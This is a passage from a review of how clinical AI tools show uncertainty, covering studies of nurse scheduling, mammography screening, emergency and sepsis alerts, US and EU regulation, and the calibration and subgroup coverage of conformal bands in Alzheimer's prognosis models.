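Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) combined interviews with measurements of what people did in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*. They tested a prototype on 16 staff at a German hospital (12 ward managers or their assistants, and four nurses). The prototype forecasts how much care patients will need and how many staff will be absent over the next 30 days.

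Each participant used three versions. One showed each forecast as a line, the second added a shaded 95% band, and the third also let users compare the previous month's forecasts with what had happened. Participants named the days that needed a change of staffing, answered other questions about the charts and rated their decision confidence from 1 to 7. For the chart questions, the table gives average F1 scores, which are 1 for someone who names exactly the right days and 0 for someone who names none of them:

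| | Line only | Line and band | Band and past forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision confidence | 5.00 | 3.94 | 4.44 |
| Days that needed action | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Days when the care forecast was least uncertain | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Days when the absence forecast was most uncertain | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |

Participants' confidence in their decisions differed significantly between the versions (p = 0.011), mainly because it was lower with the band than without it. Showing past forecasts may have restored some confidence, but that difference could be due to chance. Participants also always used that version last, and one mentioned feeling more confident by the third attempt.

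The uncertainty band did not measurably change how well people identified the days that needed action. But people struggled to find the most and least uncertain days. Many looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its widest or narrowest part, even though the screen included instructions for reading it. Some who understood the band didn't see its purpose, and one asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" An experienced planner who thought the information was of little use still gave a good answer, suggesting that spare staff be scheduled on days when the absence forecast was very uncertain.

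Decision confidence was not significantly related to performance on the chart questions (p = 0.232). The study could easily have missed a modest relationship, because it had only 16 participants and most of them found nearly all the days that needed action. The band made people less sure of their decisions, but their scores on a questionnaire about trust in the system did not differ significantly between the versions.

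Rollwagen and colleagues recommend replacing the bands with simpler signals, such as colour-coded risk categories or written warnings, and linking these to an action. They did not test these alternatives.

### Whether lower decision confidence is a harm

The researchers call the fall in confidence a negative effect and warn that showing uncertainty may be counterproductive. But an uncertainty display is partly meant to make people less sure when they have good reason to be, so whether the fall is harmful depends on which decisions it affects.

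Suppose a ward manager makes 100 staffing decisions and gets 80 right. Without an uncertainty display, she is 90% sure of every decision, so she is overconfident. The display marks 30 decisions as doubtful, and she is right about 18 of these and 62 of the other 70. If her confidence falls to 60% for the doubtful decisions and stays at 90% for the rest, it averages 81%. This is the intended effect, because she now knows where a spare nurse is most likely to be needed. But if the display just makes her less sure in general, her confidence might fall to 81% for every decision. Her average confidence would still closely match her accuracy, but she wouldn't know which decisions are more likely to be wrong.

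The nurse-scheduling study can't distinguish these cases directly, because participants rated their confidence once for each version, not for each day. The researchers had also drawn the uncertainty bands by hand to suit the tasks, so there was no real error rate to compare participants' confidence with. However, people who could not find the most uncertain days are unlikely to have become less confident about the right ones. The questions about uncertainty may also have lowered confidence by themselves, since they were the hardest, appeared only in the versions with a band, and came before the confidence rating. The fall in confidence therefore looks more like confusion than well-founded doubt, but there is no evidence that it led to worse staffing decisions.

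A justified loss of confidence can be useful if it leads a doctor to order an informative test, ask a colleague or tell the patient that the prognosis is unclear. It can also do harm if the doctor delays urgent treatment or orders tests that can't change the decision. A doctor who was already too unsure of her judgement might get worse at deciding when to act. Researchers should be just as suspicious of displays that raise confidence. In the melanoma experiment, decision confidence rose but accuracy did not measurably improve. A better test would ask people to rate their confidence on each case and check whether it falls more on the cases they get wrong.

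### Stated wishes and measured behaviour

The clearest finding across the interviews is that users need to know more than how uncertain a prediction is. The critical-care clinicians wanted to know which data were missing, some of the hospital schedulers wanted to know why the forecast was less certain on some days than on others, and the Dutch clinicians wanted to know how to act on a result. Because these requests come from different professions and concern different kinds of tool, together they are more convincing than any one small study.

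Findings differ on whether clinicians can read graphs of uncertainty. The Danish psychologists seemed to find violin plots intuitive, while the German hospital staff often misread bands. The psychologists may have had more statistical training, and a researcher sat with them and had defined the terms. They also looked at one patient at a time, whereas a peak in a 30-day forecast can draw attention away from the width of the band. The results may also differ because of how the researchers measured understanding. Kelly and colleagues inferred it from what people said, while Rollwagen and colleagues asked questions with right and wrong answers. When Frans and colleagues tested mental-health practitioners with such questions, violin plots led to about the same errors as error bars.

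People's preferences don't reliably predict what helps them, as Frans and colleagues found with dot plots. Clinicians such as the Danish psychologists also ask for evidence that a tool has been accurate, but stated accuracy hardly affected trust in the Spanish survey. Perhaps clinicians want to know that someone has validated the tool but don't adjust their trust much to the exact accuracy figure.

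Requests for explanations are harder to interpret. In a second task, Rollwagen and colleagues gave participants six suggested changes to a staff schedule with a short reason for each, and six without. Eleven of the 16 participants found the reasons useful, and several said they were more willing to act on the advice. But they accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with reasons and 4.44 without, and their confidence in their decisions hardly changed. Eye-tracking glasses showed that participants spent a larger share of their time looking at the advice, and a smaller share looking at the schedule, when reasons were given. The researchers suspect that the reasons reassured people and partly replaced their own checking. The problem was more serious in the medical-student experiment, where explanations made students more likely to follow wrong advice.

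Explanations of uncertainty might work differently, because an explanation such as "no brain scan" gives a doctor a reason to check, while one such as "this reduces overstaffing" gives a planner a reason to accept. None of these studies tested that difference. A hospital could test it by showing one group of clinicians only the amount of uncertainty and another group the amount and its main cause, then comparing how often each group orders the missing test and rejects wrong predictions.

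## Hospital use and regulatory requirements

Unlike participants in an experiment, who look at a display because the researchers put it in front of them, clinicians at work can usually ignore it. They may also see it hundreds of times a month, often with other patients waiting. Studies of tools in routine care show how much these differences matter, but most of the tools were introduced alongside other changes, so the effect of showing the model's confidence is hard to isolate.

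### A breast-screening tool that marks only the clear cases

In the German breast-screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior radiologist and decide whether to recall her for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of AI support in this programme. It covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

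The software, from the German company Vara, scores each examination from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious). It marks only those near the two ends of the scale:

| Score | What the radiologist sees | Share of examinations | Median reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | A "normal" tag in the list of cases | 56.7% | 16 seconds |
| In between | No mark | About 42% | 30 seconds |
| Very high | No mark at first, then an alert showing the suspicious area if the radiologist calls the scan normal | 1.5% | 99 seconds |

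This is a form of selective prediction, but unlike the Michigan clinicians, the radiologists don't see a message when the model abstains. For the most suspicious scans, they also have to assess the scan themselves before they see the AI's result.

Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that in some women would never have become dangerous, so the benefit to patients is less certain than the rise in detection.

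Radiologists changed their assessment after 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other alerts, and it will take two to three years of follow-up to learn how many of those women had cancer.

The "normal" tags may have made some radiologists less careful. Among the scans that the software classed as normal, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 0.23 per 1,000 in the group without AI. But these rates come from only 45 cancers and are not adjusted for differences between the groups, and some radiologists in the group without AI may also have seen the tags. Radiologists in both groups sent about 5% of these scans for discussion, which suggests that those who saw the tags did not automatically accept them.

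Eisemann and colleagues' PRAIM study can't show whether marking only the clear cases helped, because it had no comparison group of radiologists who saw an AI prediction for every scan. The gain might instead come from the AI's accuracy, the prompt to look again, or the outline of the suspicious area.

Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing, which weakens the comparison with no AI. Some read the tagged scans with the AI software and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI software at first could not zoom in on all four images at once. The researchers corrected for this by weighting the examinations so that both groups had a similar mix of radiologists and tags. Before the correction, the recall rate was higher with AI (44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4), so the finding that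 AI did not increase recalls depends heavily on the weighting. The researchers also tested for an effect where there should have been none and found almost none, which supports the correction but does not make it equivalent to randomisation.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. As in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, the confidence score may be most useful for deciding which cases people need to review.

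For either use, the score has to mean the same thing at each hospital. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography AI that did not affect patients' care, at 12 National Health Service sites in England. The new scans differed enough from the earlier ones that the developers had to reset the thresholds. Without the reset, a "normal" tag could be less reliable than radiologists expect.

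### An emergency tool that doctors stopped opening

Radiologists in PRAIM saw the tags automatically, but many tools show their output only when a doctor opens them. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a Nature Medicine study of one such tool, SHAKED, which uses several language models to advise emergency doctors. The study followed 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel units of an emergency department, only one of which had the tool.

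Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, but use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% during the study. The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% (95% interval 17% to 38%) with each additional hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 70% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 39% after four hours and 14% after eight.

Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations took 9.4 minutes less with the tool, but this could be due to chance. The developers claim in Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) that six months of use at Rambam hospital in Haifa shortened admissions by an hour and waits for specialists by 25 minutes. The study's figures are more convincing because it compared units with and without the tool over the same period.

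Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, which is plausible for the decline within shifts, although doctors may also have been busier later in their shifts. The decline over the four weeks could mean that the novelty wore off, or that doctors learned which patients the tool was useful for. The odds of their using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

A confidence score can't help a doctor who doesn't open the tool that shows it. If reading the score raised accuracy by 8 percentage points, and doctors read it for 30% of patients, the average gain would be 2.4 points. Doctors would also miss the gain late in the shift, when they are tired and might need it most. Experiments in which everyone sees the display will therefore tend to overestimate its effect in a hospital.

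One remedy is to put the information where doctors are unlikely to miss it. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this approach at neurology clinics in Tennessee, including clinics for cognitive disorders. A model estimated each patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days, and the software flagged those at 2% or more. In half of the 596 flagged visits, the clinician saw a pop-up as well as a note in the patient summary. In the other half, the clinician saw only the note. Clinicians decided to assess the patient's suicide risk in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of visits without it.

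The information was the same in both groups, so its position on the screen made a tenfold difference. A small interval printed beside a prediction is more like the note than the pop-up. But pop-ups were practical in these clinics because only 8% of visits triggered a flag. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* warns that frequent pop-ups cause alert fatigue, in which staff start to dismiss them unread. A tool that interrupted the doctor for every uncertain prediction would soon have this problem. The 42% also overstates the pop-up's effect, because clinicians recorded an assessment in only about half of the cases where they had decided to make one.

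Clinicians may not check the advice they receive. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system in African primary healthcare* reports that a language model used in 16 Kenyan clinics made harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 reviewed visits, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. The tool also removed a risk from the clinician's original notes in 118 visits, so it may have done more good than harm.

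### How staff respond to risk scores

Hospitals already use scores that continuously estimate which patients are about to deteriorate. In *DeepCARS-Identified High-Risk Patients*, Jang, Yoo and colleagues (2025) recorded how doctors at a South Korean university hospital responded to one such score, DeepCARS, which predicts cardiac arrest. When a patient's score reaches 91, the system texts the doctor and the nurses' station.

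Over a year, 830 patients reached that level. Doctors acted for 59% of them, by consulting a specialist, moving the patient to intensive care or formally deciding against life-sustaining treatment. They only observed the others. The alert alone did not determine what doctors did, since the published figures imply that they acted for about 44% of patients with scores from 91 to 93 and 74% of those with scores of 94 or more.

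Jang and colleagues suggest that doctors should pay attention to the score as well as the alert. But patients with higher scores also had faster breathing and pulses, so the doctors may have responded to the patients' condition rather than the score. The researchers also chose 94 as the cutoff because it best separated the two groups in the same data, which tends to exaggerate the difference. The hospital was short of staff at the time because its resident physicians had resigned en masse. A high score could also lead to opposite decisions, since intensive care might save one patient but only prolong the death of another. DeepCARS estimates risk without showing how uncertain the estimate is, so the study can't show how doctors would respond to uncertainty.

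A study at Stanford gives better evidence that crossing a threshold matters. The Epic Deterioration Index, which hundreds of hospitals use, runs from 0 to 100. At Stanford, a score of 65 triggered an alert for the nurse and doctor to meet and go through a checklist. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) compared patients whose highest scores fell just below and just above 65. These patients should be nearly equally ill, so a sudden difference in outcomes is probably due to the alert and what followed it.

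At the threshold, the alert reduced the share of patients who needed an emergency team, needed intensive care or had a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 20.1). It had no measurable effect on deaths. The study did not test the alert without the meeting, so the benefit may come mostly from the meeting. The result also illustrates a drawback of binary displays, because a patient whose score peaked at 64 got no meeting but would presumably have benefited almost as much as one who reached 65.

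Hospital staff respond very differently to different alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model in 2023, partly because so many were false. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* that nurses at two emergency departments in San Diego left only 5.9% of alerts from another model, COMPOSER, unanswered. The nurses answered more than half of the alerts by saying that they would notify a doctor immediately.

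COMPOSER uses conformal prediction to check whether a patient resembles those in its training data. It classes unfamiliar patients as "indeterminate" instead of giving them a score (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*). Boussina and colleagues cite an earlier finding that this cut false alarms by 75%. Nurses received 1.65 alerts each per month, and only for high scores, so the model's uncertainty reduced their workload without their having to interpret it.

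After the two hospitals introduced COMPOSER, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital, compared with an expected 11.4%. However, the expected figure is a projection from earlier months, and deaths fell significantly at only one of the hospitals. Nurses also received training and regular feedback, so the high response rate can't be attributed to COMPOSER's handling of uncertainty alone.

A deployed tool's score can also look like a probability when it isn't one. The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model gives a score from 0 to 100, but *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis. Each health system chooses its own alert threshold, so the same patient might trigger an alert in one system but not another.

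### US rules on decision support

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device unless it meets four conditions that Congress set in 2016. The fourth is that the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations to diagnose or treat a patient (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

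This condition concerns the reasons for a recommendation and does not mention its uncertainty. A screen could list the symptoms behind a diagnosis without indicating that the model is often wrong about such patients. It could also show a 70% risk with a carefully calculated interval but give the doctor no way to see where either came from. Giving reasons does not always prevent over-reliance either, since explanations made the medical students in Wuhan more likely to follow wrong advice.

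On 6 January 2026, the FDA revised its interpretation of the four conditions, replacing its 2022 guidance. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency did not ask for public comment and that the new text does not specifically mention AI. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the FDA will also ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. A single recommendation is simpler to read than a list of options, but it does not show the doctor when a second option was almost as likely.

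Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for the exemption, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. A dementia tool that reads brain scans is therefore still a device, like the Alzheimer's products the FDA has already authorised.

### The EU AI Act

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act sets transparency rules for companies that sell high-risk AI, a category that includes much medical software. These companies must give buyers instructions that state the system's accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. The instructions must also help buyers interpret the output. For a sepsis score, this might include a warning that a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis.

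Article 14, on human oversight, requires the system to be designed so that its users can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and override it. A confidence score for each patient could help with all of this, but neither article explicitly requires one. A company might instead rely on training, or have doctors record their own view before they see the AI's.

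These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for many systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now*, 2026). Hospitals already have to help staff understand the AI they use, which could include teaching them how to read an uncertainty display.

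The accuracy figure that Article 13 requires is an average across patients, while a confidence score applies to a single patient's result. The AI in the 100-case example was right for 80% of patients overall, but for only about 58% of those with a low confidence score. The 80% figure would help a hospital decide whether to buy such a tool. A doctor whose patient has a low score needs the 58% figure, and may never see the instructions that contain the average. Performance figures for particular groups are more specific, and may show, for instance, that the tool is less accurate for people under 65. But unless the software displays that warning beside the result, someone has to remember it when a 52-year-old arrives at the clinic.

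## How Alzheimer's prognosis tools forecast, and how uncertain they are

A forecast of dementia can take years to check, while a sepsis alert proves right or wrong within days. Some Alzheimer's tools show uncertainty only through a score near the middle of the scale. Others add a strip to a coloured picture or draw a band where the patient's future test results are expected to fall. Bands are the easiest to check, because researchers can count how often later results fall inside them. In doing so, researchers have found bands that are reliable on average but too narrow for some of the patients at highest risk.

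### Mild cognitive impairment and its course

People with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) have a decline that shows up on tests but still manage daily life. Progression means moving to a worse category, usually from MCI to dementia. Bruun, Frederiksen and colleagues report in *Impact of a clinical decision support tool on prediction of progression* that 5–10% of people with MCI develop dementia each year, and fewer than half have it after ten years. The rate depends on which patients a clinic sees. Of the 199 people with MCI in their study, who were followed at four European memory clinics, 32% had progressed after an average of 1.6 years, or about 20% a year.

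Prognosis tools forecast progression by combining cognitive tests with biological measurements called biomarkers. In people with Alzheimer's, spinal fluid tends to contain less of one form of the protein amyloid and more of the protein tau. MRI scans show the hippocampus, which is important for memory, shrinking and the brain's fluid-filled ventricles growing. The gene variant APOE4 raises the risk, especially in people with two copies. Bruun and colleagues note that doctors have little guidance on how to combine these results into a forecast for one person.

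Researchers often train prognosis models on data from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a North American study launched in 2003. It has followed more than 3,000 people with repeated scans and tests, as Kornilova, Laramee and Shao report in *CogVis*. Models trained on it may share the gaps in its data.

### Why the forecasts are uncertain

In *Shades of Uncertainty*, Reyes, Massoumi and colleagues (2026) list several reasons why these forecasts are uncertain. One is that the disease develops slowly and differently from person to person. The cause of the decline may also not be Alzheimer's. Of the 63 people with MCI who progressed in Bruun and colleagues' study, 22 developed a dementia other than Alzheimer's, such as vascular dementia or dementia with Lewy bodies.

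Records are also incomplete. Eslami, Tabarestani and Adjouadi (2023), in *A unique color-coded visualization system with multimodal information fusion and deep learning*, used data from 1,123 ADNI participants. At the first visit, 335 of them had no spinal-fluid results and 614 had no result from the study's main type of amyloid scan. People miss later visits too, and developers have to fill the gaps. Hariharan, Gowda and Anala (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning*, did so by copying values from the same person's earlier or later visits. A clinic has no later visits to copy from, so a model may do worse there than in a test on data filled in this way.

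Experts disagree about where MCI begins and ends, which makes some apparent errors hard to interpret. Eslami and colleagues describe a participant whom ADNI classed as having MCI at three visits and as normal at the fourth. Their model classed the person as normal throughout, and they think most of the measurements support the model.

The last problem is that doctors find out late whether a forecast was right. Bruun and colleagues describe a 76-year-old woman with MCI who still had MCI after two years but was diagnosed with Alzheimer's dementia at three. A forecast that she would remain stable was still correct when the study ended, a year before that diagnosis. By the time a doctor learns how far to trust such forecasts, the clinic may have a new scanner or updated software.

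### The disease state index

PredictND, a tool from a European research project, summarises a patient's data in a disease state index (DSI) between 0 and 1. Its developers trained it on people with established Alzheimer's and on healthy people. For each test, the software first calculates how closely the patient's result, x, resembles the results of people with Alzheimer's:

fitness(x) = FN(x) / (FN(x) + FP(x))

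FN(x) is the share of Alzheimer's patients the test would miss with a cut-off of x, and FP(x) is the share of healthy people it would wrongly flag. Suppose 40% of Alzheimer's patients have a larger hippocampus than a particular patient, and 10% of healthy people have a smaller one. If doctors used her hippocampal volume as the cut-off, they would miss that 40% and wrongly flag that 10%. Her fitness, FN(x) / (FN(x) + FP(x)), is therefore 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

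The software then weights each test by how well it separates the two groups:

relevance = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Sensitivity is the share of Alzheimer's patients that the test detects, and specificity is the share of healthy people that it correctly clears. If these are 85% and 75% for hippocampal volume, its relevance is 0.6. A useless test has a relevance of 0 and a perfect one has a relevance of 1. The index is the weighted average:

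DSI = Σ (relevance × fitness) / Σ relevance

If the patient also took a memory test with a relevance of 0.4, and her fitness on it was 0.3, her DSI is (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.60.

The screen shows the calculation as a tree of boxes called the disease state fingerprint. Red boxes mark results that resemble those of people with Alzheimer's, blue boxes mark results that resemble those of healthy people, and larger boxes count more in the calculation. This patient's doctor would see a large red box for the hippocampus and a smaller blue one for memory.

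The DSI measures how closely a patient resembles people who already have Alzheimer's, so a DSI of 0.60 does not mean a 60% risk of dementia. The formula includes neither a time span nor the rate at which people progress. A value near 0.5 can mean that every result was ambiguous or that clear results conflicted, and the boxes show which. The DSI also doesn't reflect how much data went into it. With the hippocampal scan alone, this patient's DSI would be 0.8, the same as for someone with ten tests that all had a fitness of 0.8.

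Middle values do give a rough warning that the index's prediction may be wrong. Bruun and colleagues tested the index on 429 people with MCI or with memory complaints that tests could not confirm. For the 203 people with a DSI of at most 0.2 or at least 0.8, the index alone was correct in about 96% of cases. Its overall accuracy was close to the clinicians' 76%, which implies it was correct for only about 58% of the people with values in between. Part of its success at low values comes from the short follow-up, during which 80% of the participants did not progress.

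### A picture with an uncertainty strip

Eslami and colleagues' model, ML4VisAD, uses data from a person's first visit to draw its forecast as a small square image, with four vertical bars for that visit and 6, 12 and 24 months later. Green means normal, blue means MCI and red means Alzheimer's, so three blue bars followed by a red one show a person with MCI who develops Alzheimer's between one and two years after the first visit. The researchers left out three cognitive scores because ADNI's diagnoses depend on them or closely match them, which would have made the task too easy.

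A black strip beside the four bars is used to show uncertainty. Every image in the training data has the same strip, and the researchers reason that a perfect model would reproduce it exactly. If the strip comes out distorted, the model has presumably added errors to the rest of the image too. They call this a first step and say the effect needs more study.

A clean strip could accompany a confident but wrong forecast, because the strip never varies and a network can learn to draw it without learning anything about the patient. The strip also doesn't represent a probability, so nobody can check it the way they would check a 70% risk. A useful test would compare the strips from correct forecasts with those from wrong ones.

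Three raters, apparently including two of the researchers, classified people by looking at the model's images. They classified 82% of people correctly when they only had to separate normal from impaired people and a small group of unusual cases. This fell to 68% when they also had to distinguish between Alzheimer's, stable MCI and MCI that progressed.

Reyes and colleagues adapted the model for experiments with users and reversed the meaning of the black strip. In the original, an intact strip means the forecast is reliable. In their version, a filled strip means high uncertainty and an empty one means low uncertainty, so a doctor who had learned one version would misread the other.

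### Bands around future measurements

Trajectory models forecast a measurement over several years, with a band around the forecast to show its uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (Tassopoulou, Stamouli and colleagues, 2025) forecasts the volumes of the hippocampus and ventricles for 2,200 people from ADNI and a study of ageing in Baltimore. People came for scans at irregular times, so the researchers adapted conformal prediction, which sets the width of a band from the model's past errors. For each past patient, they took the largest error at any visit, relative to the model's uncertainty at that visit. The resulting band is meant to contain all future measurements for 90% of new patients.

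They tried this with five kinds of model. The models' original bands were unreliable. Two covered noticeably more than 90% of patients, and three covered less. After the conformal adjustment, all five covered close to 90%. The bands also widened with time, as they should.

Hariharan and colleagues forecast five years ahead in six-month steps, using data from 2,039 ADNI participants. Their model simulates 200 possible futures for each patient, and the spread of these gives a 90% interval at each step. These are credible intervals, which come from the model's own probabilities and have no conformal guarantee. On ADNI participants held back from training, they covered about as much as they should, or slightly more:

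| Measurement | Coverage of 90% intervals | Width at 6 months | Width at 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDR-SB, a clinician's rating of memory and daily functioning | 94.1% | 1.49 | 3.82 |
| Orientation questions from a 30-point cognitive test | 96.5% | 1.95 | 3.41 |
| Hippocampal volume | 89.4% | 1.15 | 1.70 |

The widths are in standardised units. Between six months and five years, the interval for the clinician's rating grows to more than two and a half times its original width, while the one for the hippocampus grows by about half.

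Although the model had good coverage of these measurements, it did not predict well when dementia would start. In the simulations, people with MCI developed dementia after a median of 2.0 years, compared with the three to five years that Hariharan and colleagues cite for ADNI. They suspect that the training data contained too many late visits, when people were about to progress or had just done so. The date of onset may matter more to a family planning care than the volume of the hippocampus. Simulated patients also never return to a milder category, although some ADNI participants do, so the model leaves out one source of uncertainty.

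The model divides its uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. For the clinician's rating, the epistemic part makes up 10% of total uncertainty overall, but 27% for people with MCI and 36% for people with dementia. The overall figure is hard to reconcile with the other two, because those two groups made up more than 60% of the records.

Epistemic uncertainty did prove useful when the researchers tested the model on 300 people from OASIS-3, a study at Washington University. The model's average accuracy across the three diagnoses fell from 88% to 75%, and its epistemic uncertainty rose by between 21% and 47%, depending on the measurement. The 30% of records with the highest epistemic uncertainty contained about 61% of the wrong diagnoses. Experts who reviewed those records could catch most of the errors, but they would miss the 39% in records with lower uncertainty. Accuracy fell partly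 because OASIS-3 lacks several of the test scores that the model uses, which the researchers replaced with ADNI averages.

### Treating the worst case as the forecast

Tassopoulou and colleagues also used their bands to identify people with MCI who were likely to develop Alzheimer's. The usual method flags people whose hippocampus is forecast to shrink quickly. Theirs uses the lower edge of the band, which is close to the worst case. With one of the adjusted models, this raised the share of future Alzheimer's patients flagged from 74.0% to 91.5%, but lowered the share of flagged people who progressed from 43.2% to 39.5%.

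The study included 258 people who progressed and 462 who did not. The percentages therefore imply that the new score found about 45 more of the people who progressed and raised about 110 more false alarms. It would have flagged about 83% of the whole group, though only 36% progressed, so a doctor could learn little about a person's risk from a flag. This might be acceptable if the next step were a cheap and harmless test, but a doctor who always went by the worse end of the uncertainty band would soon regard nearly all her patients with MCI as high-risk.

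### Forecasts made before the outcomes existed

Most of these tests use old records, with the later visits hidden from the model. TADPOLE, an international forecasting competition, set a stricter test. Its design paper, *TADPOLE Challenge* (2018), explains that teams had to submit month-by-month forecasts of ADNI participants' diagnoses, scores on a cognitive test and ventricle volumes before the next round of measurements.

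The best forecast of diagnosis scored 0.931 on a scale where 1 is perfect, according to *TADPOLE Challenge* (2020). This roughly means that when two people had different diagnoses, it ranked them correctly 93% of the time. The best forecast of ventricle volume was off by an average of 0.41% of the volume inside the skull. *The Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Of Longitudinal Evolution (TADPOLE) Challenge* (2020) says the test data remain available for developers to compare newer models.

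We can learn little about uncertainty from these scores. The organisers required probabilities and used them in some of the scoring, but a ranking score stays the same if a team makes all its forecasts overconfident without changing their order. Diagnosis scores may also be high partly because people often keep the same diagnosis from one visit to the next. In Hariharan and colleagues' tests, a simple model that used only data from the latest visit predicted the next diagnosis with an average accuracy of 87%, compared with 88% for their full model.

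### The coverage audit

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, checked how often conformal bands for Alzheimer's forecasts meet their coverage target on average but miss it in particular groups. They used data from 400 people in ADNI and 658 in OASIS-3 to forecast biomarkers and cognitive scores 12, 24 and 48 months after a single visit. A band counted as correct only if it contained every measurement at a visit (up to 26 in ADNI).

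Before looking at the results, the researchers chose the highest-risk group for each characteristic, such as age, genes and symptom severity. Sex has no obvious high-risk group, so they used men. This gave nine groups in ADNI and eight in OASIS-3. With two forecasting models and two targets (90% and 95%), there were 68 combinations to check.

The paper tests two standard ways of making bands. A shared band uses the errors of all past patients, while a separate band uses only those of past patients in the same group. Coverage was more than one percentage point below target in 57 of the 68 combinations, although average coverage across all patients was on target. The abstract attributes all 57 failures to shared bands, but in the detailed results, shared bands fell short in 44% of the combinations (about 30) and separate bands in 71% (about 48). The total of 57 therefore seems to include every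 combination in which at least one method fell short.

The table gives coverage for some of the ADNI groups with one of the two models. The "repaired" columns show the researchers' own method.

| Group | Shared, 90% target | Separate, 90% target | Repaired, 90% target | Shared, 95% target | Separate, 95% target | Repaired, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 90.6% | 92.4% | 91.0% | 97.8% | 93.5% | 96.0% |
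| Two copies of APOE4 | 86.7% | 55.6% | 91.1% | 95.6% | 57.8% | 93.3% |
| Cognitive score below 24 out of 30 | 88.9% | 71.1% | 88.9% | 95.6% | 66.7% | 95.6% |
| CDR-SB above 4 (more severe symptoms) | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 72.5% | 95.0% |

The figures for men come from 277 visits, but those for each of the other groups come from only 40 to 45, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, though larger gaps are less likely to be. Across both studies, coverage with shared bands fell short by an average of 6.1 points (95% interval 3.3 to 8.9) for groups defined by genes or symptoms. The average shortfall was 0.0 points for groups defined by sex, age, education or race, but coverage was still about 5 points too low for people aged 80 or over and up to 9 points too low for people with little education.

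### Rare groups and heavy tails

Separate bands for each patient group fail mainly because some groups are rare. Suppose a clinic has only nine past patients with two copies of APOE4. The widest band it can justify from their errors is set by the largest error. By the ranking argument behind conformal prediction, a new patient's error has a 9 in 10 chance of being no larger than that, so the clinic can't guarantee more than 90% coverage, however good the model is. With n past patients, the limit is n / (n + 1), so a 95% target needs at least 19.

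When there are too few patients, the standard solution is to make the band infinitely wide, which guarantees that it contains the true value but makes it useless to a doctor. Zhong and colleagues instead used the largest past error, which keeps the band readable but causes some of the failures they report. Across 1,346 small sets of ADNI patients, actual coverage differed from theoretical coverage by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The 58% coverage for people with two copies of APOE4 is about what would be expected from a band based on one or two past patients.

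Shared bands fail instead because large errors are more common in some groups than in others, as among the fast-declining patients in the earlier conformal example. Adding data from thousands more past patients won't change this.

A coverage guarantee that holds on average across all patients allows much lower coverage in small groups than in large ones. If a 90% band misses 10 of 100 patients, a group of 80 can include at most 10 misses, so its coverage is at least 87.5%. A group of 10 could include all 10 misses, which would make its coverage 0%.

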